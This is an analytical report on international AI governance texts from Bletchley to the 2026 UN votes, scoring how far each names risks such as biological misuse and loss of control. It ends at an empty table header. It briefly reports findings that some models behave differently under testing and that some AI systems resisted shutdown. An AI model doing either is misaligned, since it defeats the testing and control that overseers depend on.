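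"Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting the systems themselves. Read this way, the phrase covers keeping hackers out of a bank's chatbot, but not stopping hackers from using a chatbot to break into the bank. The Trusted AI Commons has more potential because a developer could contribute a test for dangerous biological knowledge for others to run, although the declaration doesn't ask anyone to do so.

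The words "catastrophic", "control", "frontier", "misuse" and "biological" do not appear anywhere in the text, nor do "risk", "safety", "safe", "harm", "governance" or "human rights". The omissions go well beyond the dangers that divide experts. Bias, privacy and deceptive content are also missing, although all three were in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China supported. The closest the governments come to admitting a drawback is a mention of AI's "growing demands" on energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

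Companies also made two pledges of their own, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, they will use anonymised data on how people use AI to inform policy on jobs and skills. The second, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is to build tests and datasets for languages and cultures that existing ones neglect. The stated aim is better performance for diverse populations, though such tests might well improve safety too, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a less common language. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised not to deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep severe risks below a limit.

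### How Washington, Beijing and Moscow endorsed the same text

The New Delhi declaration contains little of what seems to have bothered the United States in Paris. It does not use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable". The Paris statement also backed the UN's plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, whereas the New Delhi declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". Its phrase about industry-led voluntary measures could have come from an American policy paper. India may have drafted the declaration with the United States in mind, or the Americans may have asked for changes in January. The Council of the EU's draft of 10 February already had all these features, so any such bargaining took place before then.

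The declaration included themes that China promotes: open-source AI, affordable access for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty. These suited Russia too, but the host probably mattered to it as much as the text. The earlier hosts, Britain, South Korea and France, had imposed sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine. India had not, and it buys Russian oil and weapons and belongs to BRICS with Russia.

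Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration while at war with each other, and so did Iran and Israel. They could do so because it would not require them to deal with each other. Governments could also endorse it for their own reasons. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) lists "strengthening global AI governance" as one of the EU's aims in endorsing it, though the declaration never uses the word "governance".

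Reports give different totals for the endorsers because governments kept joining after the summit.

| Total | Countries | Organisations | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 86 | 2 | The count on 21 February 2026 |
| 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh |
| 91 | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica and Guatemala, by 24 February |
| 92 | 90 | 2 | Colombia |

The first total comes from Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the second from an intermediate list in Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), and the third from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia is on the foreign ministry's current list but not on the embassy's, which makes it the latest to join. Some Indian reports used the figure "91 countries", which was never correct, and the right figure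 is now 92.

### The safety report published alongside the summits

Governments at these summits had information about severe risks. They had commissioned a scientific report at Bletchley, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each within weeks of a summit.

The preliminary version prepared for Seoul, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". Eight months later, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was still cautious. It listed "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" among the hypothesised outcomes of losing control, but said researchers had described the pathways to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It added that losing control of a system need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses,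 for example, have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Outcomes might include extinction, but the pathways are sketchy | Existing systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously |
| Biological misuse | Models can give some help with reproducing known weapons, and one system's plans sometimes beat those of experts with internet access | Models match or exceed experts on relevant tests, such as troubleshooting virology experiments |
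| Testing | Tests can miss dangerous abilities | Some models behave differently when they are being tested, which makes dangerous abilities harder to measure |
| United States | Nominated an adviser | Did not |

The evidence on biological risks became considerably stronger between the two editions. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. The finding about tests also matters for loss of control, since a system that behaves well only when tested is hard to certify as safe.

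More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The nominating countries include China, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not Russia. All 29 countries except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month the report came out, although the declaration mentions none of the dangers the report details.

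That support was limited, because the advisers only gave technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content. Nominating an expert therefore doesn't commit China or Brazil to the finding on biological weapons, but it does suggest that neither government thinks the subject is illegitimate or a Western pretext.

The United States had nominated an adviser for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. It commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed, and the Commerce Department gave no public reason. The refusal may have been part of a general withdrawal from international projects rather than a dispute over the science, since Washington had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. It was evidently still willing to join some projects, though, because it endorsed the New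 Delhi declaration less than three weeks after the report was published. American policy since 2025 has been fairly consistent. The administration accepts texts that promote adoption and leave companies in charge, and declines to endorse those that might support regulation or a larger role for international bodies. This policy does not rule out concern about AI-made pathogens, which the government's own testing centre continued to study.

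### A lost purpose or a wider membership

Many supporters of the earlier summits thought that the series had abandoned its purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell felt that Paris had moved away from risk towards "commercial opportunities", according to The Straits Times. Criticism also came from within the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* treats Paris as part of a broader turn towards lighter regulation, in which the EU also backed away from its strictest proposals.

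The critics' best evidence is the work the summits left unfinished. Ministers in Seoul had planned to propose risk thresholds by the Paris meeting, but the plan was not taken up at either Paris or New Delhi. Lawfare warns that leaders who do nothing now may later have to act under great time pressure, without the infrastructure or trust they would need. For example, it would be harder to agree on what counts as a dangerous model during an outbreak traced to an AI-designed pathogen.

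The Straits Times commentary seems to overstate American pressure in calling it the main reason risk was pushed aside in Paris. France had chosen the summit's name and main themes before Trump won the election in November 2024, and Macron wanted to promote French AI companies. The United States then refused to endorse the final text. American pressure explains more of the New Delhi text, which leaves out almost everything the United States was known to dislike.

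Indian officials see the change as progress. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, describes "a broad-based global consensus" on using AI for economic growth and the benefit of society. The officials' argument deserves more respect than safety advocates usually give it. New Delhi's declaration has 90 countries, up from 28 at Bletchley, most of which were rich or large. Most of the 90 governments will never regulate a frontier developer in their own country. They have to decide whether their schools and clinics can afford AI made elsewhere, and they would have little reason to attend summits that ignored this. These countries also matter for safety in the long run, because companies can build data centres in many countries and could easily avoid a rule that only a few of them observe.

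But India didn't have to drop the risks to win over developing countries. Kenya and Indonesia had endorsed the Seoul passages on biological weapons and evasion of oversight. Five months after Paris, the BRICS leaders combined demands for access with warnings about bias, job losses and disinformation, but none of those warnings made it into the New Delhi text. It seems more likely that India left the risks out to include the great powers, above all the United States. India may have thought it worthwhile to get Washington, Beijing and Moscow on one list. That could prove useful if a later host can get the same governments to discuss something harder, which no host has tried so far.

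### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi declaration left out, though "safe use" could mean anything from protecting patients' data to preventing an epidemic. Officials say the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments, and they plan a series of consultations called Road to Geneva with governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

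The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to oversee the summit's direction. Her background may help if Switzerland wants to give the scientific report a larger role. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

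Switzerland's public statements so far give little sign that it will put catastrophic risks back on the agenda. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, spoke for about 40 countries at a UN meeting in July 2026 and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. He wants to include developing countries and to link rule-making, science and practical uses of AI more closely. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Switzerland's, in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

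The Swiss could draw on a newer text, whose name is easily confused with that of the 2025 statement. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the Dutch publication of the November 2026 declaration that Canada also issued. In it, governments describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. The declaration came from outside the summit series, but it shows that some governments are again willing to use "safety" in a title.

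### Naming levels

| Risk | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 0 | 0 | No mention in either text |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | New Delhi covers security in AI systems, not attacks that use them |
| Loss of control | 1 | 0 | Paris wants AI to be safe and praises the work of Bletchley and Seoul |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | 0 | No mention in either text |
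| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | No mention in either text |
| Disinformation | 2 | 0 | Paris refers to risks to information integrity |
| Bias and rights | 1 | 0 | Paris treats human rights as a principle |
| Jobs | 1 | 1 | Paris sets up observatories on AI and work; New Delhi supports reskilling |
| Concentration | 3 | 1 | Paris names market concentration and launches a public-interest platform; New Delhi supports affordable access |

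Loss of control barely earns its 1 in Paris, and a stricter reader would give it a 0. Jobs was harder to score because the governments agreed on a concrete action, which would normally earn a 3, but wrote neutrally about AI's "impacts" on the job market and never named unemployment or worse conditions as a danger.

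## The UN General Assembly on civilian AI

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. That consensus broke down in 2026, with votes on the members of a scientific panel in February and on a Russian text in November. None of the three resolutions uses the terms "catastrophic" or "loss of control", and nothing in the reported debates suggests that the later votes were about those risks.

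| Date | Decision | Who led it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe AI for development | United States | No vote |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries | China | No vote |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica | No vote |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | UN secretary-general, who proposed the list | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
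| November 2026 | Committee approval of a draft on the panel and the dialogue | Russia | 79 to 57, with probably 47 abstentions |

The part of a resolution's number before the slash identifies the Assembly's annual session, so 78/265 is the 265th resolution of the 78th session. All of these texts exclude military AI, which the Assembly handles in separate resolutions.

### Two resolutions in 2024

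The United States introduced UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, including three BRICS members: Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

The resolution is mainly about development. Governments want AI to help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and schooling, and they describe AI's risks largely as obstacles to those goals. They warn that "improper or malicious" design or use of AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, reinforce bias, undermine "information integrity" and intrude on people's privacy. The last risk they list is that it could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

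This clause is the closest the Assembly came to naming a severe risk. "Compound" is probably a verb here, meaning that AI would make existing threats worse. The clause could equally cover a terrorist group with a pathogen or a gang of online fraudsters, and an "accident" could be anything from a crashed delivery robot to a model that nobody can shut down.

When introducing the resolution, the American delegate went further than its text and noted AI's "many existential challenges", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The delegate may have meant only that the challenges were very serious. But the US government had endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley four months earlier, so the word's absence from the resolution is poor evidence that the government had stopped worrying about such risks. The drafters may have expected other states to object to the word, or thought it didn't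 belong in a resolution about development.

The resolution is more forceful about human rights. The Assembly emphasises that they "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout an AI system's life cycle, a phrase that Russia reused in 2026. It also calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The call is only a recommendation, but few of the declarations ask governments to stop doing anything. The resolution has no equivalent for safety, such as asking developers to stop work on a model they cannot control.

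The Assembly also treats human oversight as a matter of individual rights. Its examples are human review of automated decisions, human alternatives to automated systems, and redress for people whom a decision has harmed. If a computer cut off a woman's benefits, for example, she could ask an official to review her case. Two months later, the Seoul ministers were worried about AI systems evading human oversight, which a right of appeal would not prevent.

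The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, in July 2024. It repeats the American sentence about "improper or malicious" AI almost word for word, but replaces the list of consequences with the vague phrase "could pose potential risks and challenges". The Assembly does name algorithmic bias and racism, and asks governments to act against them. It also notes "with concern" that the digital divide is widening.

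Most of the rest is about help for developing countries, such as training, joint laboratories, better infrastructure and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". This condition protects companies that do not want to give their technology away. The passages on open-source AI are balanced too, mentioning "potential risks" as well as benefits and twice placing open source "among other methods and business models", so that the Assembly does not appear to prefer it.

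ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that the resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" but strongly criticised a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI. The two governments could evidently agree on a UN text even while in dispute over the technology itself. Neither had much to lose from the text, since it called for no limits on what either country built.

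### A panel and a dialogue

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy that provided for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly took almost another year to agree on how the two would work, which it set out in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. They write one main report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a kind of model is dangerous, but could not recommend that governments ban it.

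The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and others. The Assembly gave it seven subjects, including safe AI, human rights, open models and "robust human oversight", but named no specific danger under any of them. Severe risks could come up under safe AI or human oversight, but no government has to raise them.

Negotiators also weakened what the Dialogue might produce. Under a July 2025 draft, governments would have negotiated a "declaration reflecting common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will instead hold consultations "to agree on common understandings". The resolution doesn't specify what form these understandings will take, so they could be much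 looser than a negotiated declaration.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but some members made clear that they had made concessions. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, Iraq said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. According to the United Nations, Iraq's delegate added that this should not be mistaken for compromise on the group's core priorities, which were help with building AI capacity and a real part in making the rules. The consensus of August 2025 left open who would turn the Dialogue's discussions into conclusions and how, and members split over that question fifteen months later.

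### The vote on the panel's members

The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 names, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, which is not evidence of support or opposition.

According to the UN's account, the American delegate wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about where its reports might lead. She argued that the UN was the wrong body to deal with AI's dangers, but did not, in that account, dispute that AI was dangerous.

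America's allies disagreed with its position. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The British delegate asked the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted help for developing countries to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Guterres presented the panel as a way for all states to discuss AI "on an equal footing".

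Ukraine's abstention was also unrelated to AI's risks. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who, its delegate said, helped to run a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject one nominee and accept the other 39.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026), and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to a UN press release (2026). A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

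The panel's findings on control go well beyond the resolutions. The panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and some AI systems have resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

"No guarantee" means that nobody has shown how to keep advanced systems under control in every case, not that people will lose control. A system that resists being shut down can still be shut down. The second finding is therefore worrying evidence of what the Seoul ministers called a "propensity" to evade oversight, but it doesn't show that anyone has permanently lost control of a system.

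Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports would be weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated groups. But governments outside the West may find the panel harder to dismiss because the Assembly appointed its members, who come from all five UN regions. They include Jian Wang of China, Martha Palmer of the United States and the Russian expert.

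No government has endorsed the panel's findings. The 117 states that voted for the panel in February approved its members, five months before it published anything. China's support for the panel and the United States' opposition to it therefore don't show whether either government thinks AI might escape human control.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia (UN (2026)). It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives higher figures, more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). By either count, far more governments took part than at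 any AI summit since Bletchley.

The meeting's written outcome was a summary by the co-chairs. The recurring themes CADE picks out are the gap between rich and poor countries, AI capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. None of these is a severe risk, but CADE's list is not exhaustive, and the panel had issued its warning only days before the delegates met.

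As at Bletchley, the chair's summary doesn't bind governments, which did not negotiate its wording. It is easier to write because the co-chairs can report that a point came up without getting 163 delegations to accept it. But it is awkward to quote in a resolution, because a remark by some delegates in Geneva can then look like the Assembly's agreed position. Several governments accused Russia of using the summary in this way.

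### The Russian draft

In November 2026 Russia brought a draft on the panel and the Dialogue to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every member state. According to RAPSI, Russia wanted governments to review the first year's work and confirm their support for it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. China had gathered a much longer and more varied list of co-sponsors in 2024.

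The committee approved the text by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while RAPSI and Kommersant, relying on a Russian diplomat, report 42. The figure of 47 is probably right, although it could have been copied by mistake from the committee's vote on trade, which also had 47 abstentions. It brings the number of states taking part to 183, the same as in the vote on sand and dust storms and one fewer than in the trade vote. With 42, the total would be only 178.

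Abstentions don't affect whether a text passes, but they weaken any claim that it has broad support. If the figure of 47 abstentions is right, 104 of the 183 states did not vote for the draft.

| Government | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others |
| EU, represented by Ireland | Opposed | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks |
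| United Kingdom | Opposed | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Opposed | Mainly procedural |
| Russia | In favour | The draft created no duplicate process and served developing countries |
| Cuba | In favour | Developing countries need a real role in creating AI and in setting its rules |
| Mexico | In favour | Supported the text, but wanted states to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
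| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Dialogue |

The United States probably objected less to the mention of open source than to the weight Russia's draft gave it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that critics had complained that the draft put too much emphasis on open-source technology. The United States had accepted open source in 2024, when the Chinese text presented it as one method among others, and had allowed it again in 2025 as a subject for the Dialogue.

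The separate process that worried the EU is most likely the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session that starts in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. A resolution in 2026 could give Russia and its supporters agreed wording to cite in those talks. Mexico, which voted in favour, seems to have shared this concern to a lesser degree.

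### Who makes the rules

Kommersant quotes the draft as stating that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Apart from the translation, this wording is the same as in the American resolution of March 2024. The United States voted against the draft, but it can hardly have objected to a sentence from its own resolution.

The Assembly had already accepted much of the rest of Russia's draft without a vote, including capacity-building, technology transfer, and linguistic and cultural diversity. The bigger changes concerned authority. In 2024 the Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, while Russia's draft would give it such a role in the global discussion of AI as a whole. The draft also called for stronger digital sovereignty, a phrase the three earlier resolutions did not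 use. Both changes are close to what the BRICS leaders had asked for in Rio.

Chumakov rejected the procedural explanation. He said Western states were trying to postpone important decisions and were hiding behind "various tricks". He has a point about the United States, whose opposition to UN governance of AI extends well beyond this draft, but the charge fits the EU badly. The EU had praised the panel in August 2025 and again in February 2026, when it took the opposite side from Washington. If it had wanted to stop the UN from working on AI, either occasion would have been a better time to object.

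Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats the Geneva meeting as part of a growing split between Washington and Beijing. The votes only partly fit that description. Almost no other country sided with the United States in February, but 56 did in November. The American position on the UN's role had barely changed between the votes, so most of the difference must come from the proposal itself. Russia's authorship surely made it harder for European governments to vote yes while the war in Ukraine continued, though none gave that as a reason.

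One disagreement, over Russia's wording on the concentration of technology, did concern a risk, though it was partly about whom to blame. Chumakov did not name the states that objected to the wording, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, would be an obvious candidate. No report of the debate mentions biological weapons or loss of control, and a government that feared both could have voted either way.

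The recorded vote was also fairly ordinary, since the committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved. It even voted on the text on sand and dust storms, because the United States objected to a reference to meetings in Tehran. But that text passed by 179 votes to 3 and the trade text by 134 to 3, so the 57 votes against the AI draft were unusual.

The General Assembly's plenary still has to consider the draft the committee approved, and is due to do so in December 2026. The result will probably be similar, since the same states vote there. The Dialogue moves to New York in 2027, and the co-chairs' consultations there will give governments their next chance to name a severe risk in a UN text on civilian AI. The panel's report will make that easier to propose, but Russia's draft has probably made governments more suspicious of anyone who proposes wording.

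### Naming levels

| Risk | 78/265, March 2024 | 78/311, July 2024 | 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias and rights | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Jobs | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentration | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decision to leave out military AI explains the zeros for nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but not the zeros for CBRN and cyber misuse. The same is true of the BRICS statement. The American text mentions "threats from malicious actors", but the phrase is too general to count as a reference to either CBRN or cyber misuse.

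All three scores for loss of control are generous. The Chinese text scores 1 only because it includes a call for AI to be "safe", and a stricter reader would give it a 0. The other two texts at least mention human oversight.

The American text scores 3 on disinformation because governments back tools for labelling AI-generated content, and 3 on jobs because they support research into AI's effects on workers and help for those it harms. The Chinese text mentions workforce skills only as something poorer countries need in order to use AI, and doesn't suggest that AI might put people out of work. Concentration was the hardest to score because the Assembly repeatedly expresses concern about countries that lack AI, which implies a concern about who has it, but never objects to a few companies or states holding most of it.

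The Russian draft has no column because the plenary has not adopted it. It would score at least 2 for concentration, based on Chumakov's account. The panel's report would score at least 2 for loss of control, but scientists wrote it, and no government has endorsed its findings.

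## UN votes on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military uses of AI, covering nuclear command and control, autonomous weapons, and military AI in general. The United States and Russia voted against all three, while China voted for the general resolution and abstained on the other two. The civilian declarations cover neither nuclear command nor autonomous weapons, so these votes are the best public evidence of where governments stand on either issue.

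### Why military AI has its own forums

In the General Assembly, texts on weapons go to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Russia's draft on civilian AI went to the Second Committee. Two other forums work outside the Assembly.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, then the full Assembly (the plenary) | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, on recommendations |
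| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in Geneva | The 128 countries that have ratified the treaty | Consensus, on rules that can become binding |
| REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | Governments the hosts invite | Each government decides whether to endorse |

Governments rarely explain why they exclude military AI from civilian declarations, but the likely reasons are practical. Defence ministries guard their secrets and would want to approve every line of the text. EU members largely control their own national security policy, so the EU could not easily endorse military commitments on their behalf. A host that wants many signatories also has good reason to avoid the subject on which the great powers are least flexible.

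Covering military and non-military AI in separate texts leaves a gap, because an army can use the same general-purpose model as an insurance company. If officers use the model to summarise intercepted messages before an air strike, a declaration on "non-military" AI doesn't apply. A text on autonomous weapons may not apply either, because a person still chooses the target.

### The three votes of 2025

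States vote on each text twice, first in committee and then in the plenary. The totals usually differ a little because some delegations miss one of the votes. The figures in the table are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Text | Committee | Plenary, 1 December | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 115-8-44 (31 October) | 118-9-44 | United States, Russia, France, United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea | China, India, Pakistan |
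| Military AI in general | 163-5-5 (6 November) | 167-5-5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 156-5-8 (6 November) | 164-6-7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | China |

The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the committee roll calls on the first two texts. The plenary results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It names the nine states that voted against the nuclear text but not those that abstained, so the three nuclear abstentions in the table are from the committee vote. For autonomous weapons, the positions are from the plenary, and the committee total is from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

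The general text was the easiest to support. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, and its main practical step was three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom co-sponsored it, and China and India voted for it in committee.

The committee votes also show how far each bloc held together:

| | G7 | BRICS |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | None in favour, 3 against, 4 abstaining | 7 in favour, 1 against, 2 abstaining |
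| Military AI in general | 6 in favour, 1 against | 7 in favour, 1 against, 1 abstaining, 1 not voting |

On military AI in general, most G7 and BRICS members voted the same way. The United States broke with its six G7 partners and Russia with most of BRICS, while Iran abstained and the United Arab Emirates did not vote. The blocs did divide over nuclear command, but probably more because of nuclear weapons than because of AI.

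### Human control of nuclear weapons

Mexico led the nuclear text, with co-sponsors that included Austria, Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland and Kazakhstan. They worried that technical faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). For example, the Arms Control Association explains that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that inform a nuclear decision, and leaders might then launch in haste. A president who personally gives the order could still make a terrible mistake if the software had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

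The Assembly demanded that people keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This covers every system from the networks that carry warnings to those that carry orders. A promise that only a human will decide to use nuclear weapons is narrower, because a government could keep it while letting AI sort radar data with little supervision.

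The United States, Britain and France had already accepted something close to the principle in 2022, when they told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yet the three Western countries voted against Mexico's text and China abstained. A vote against it therefore does not show that a government wants AI to control its nuclear weapons.

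The nuclear powers may have disliked the rest of the resolution. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states endorse in principle but have been slow to pursue. The result also resembles an ordinary disarmament vote. On the same day, 119 states voted for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, one more than voted for Mexico's text. The ban resolution drew 45 votes against and 12 abstentions, compared with 9 and 44 for Mexico's. Many of the states that usually oppose disarmament texts evidently abstained when the subject was human control.

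Most of those abstentions came from America's allies. In committee, 29 of the 44 came from members of NATO, the military alliance that relies on American nuclear weapons, and Japan and South Korea also abstained. No NATO member voted in favour. Australia also relies on American protection but supported the text. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for one of the disputed paragraphs but abstained on the whole text, so they presumably objected to only part of it.

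France and Britain both co-sponsored the general text on military AI but then opposed the one on nuclear command. They must therefore have objected to something in the nuclear text rather than to any UN discussion of military AI. The votes do not show whether they objected to the disarmament language or the breadth of the demand.

### What Washington and Moscow objected to

The American delegation supported a similar general text in 2024 but said the new one risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association.

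The United States read a lot into three days of informal talks, after which UN officials would write a summary. Its worry makes more sense as one about precedent, since talks that the UN convenes every year can slowly become a negotiation, which is more or less what the sponsors hope for. The objection also matches what the United States said about the UN's civilian AI panel three months later, so it probably reflects a general policy towards UN bodies more than a view about battlefield AI.

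In separate votes on three of the disputed paragraphs in the general text, the United States cast the only vote against, while Russia abstained. US opposition was therefore at times firmer than Russia's, even though the United States had supported the subject a year earlier.

Russia, by contrast, has argued for years that the CCW is the right place to discuss autonomous weapons, that parallel talks elsewhere duplicate its work, and that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. The argument about duplication is reasonable, since small delegations struggle to follow several sets of talks. But the CCW acts by consensus, so Russia can block any decision there, which it cannot do in the General Assembly. Russia also took almost the opposite position on civilian AI, where its November 2026 draft would give the UN a central role.

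### Three years of votes on autonomous weapons

Austria has led the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about an "emerging arms race", miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of such weapons to non-state groups, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

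These dangers come mainly from how people would use the weapons. A commander who can send machines without risking soldiers may attack sooner, and two automated forces may escalate before anyone can call the other side. Both problems could arise even if the weapons did exactly what their operators wanted, so the resolution adds little on the kind of loss of control that worried the ministers in Seoul.

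| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
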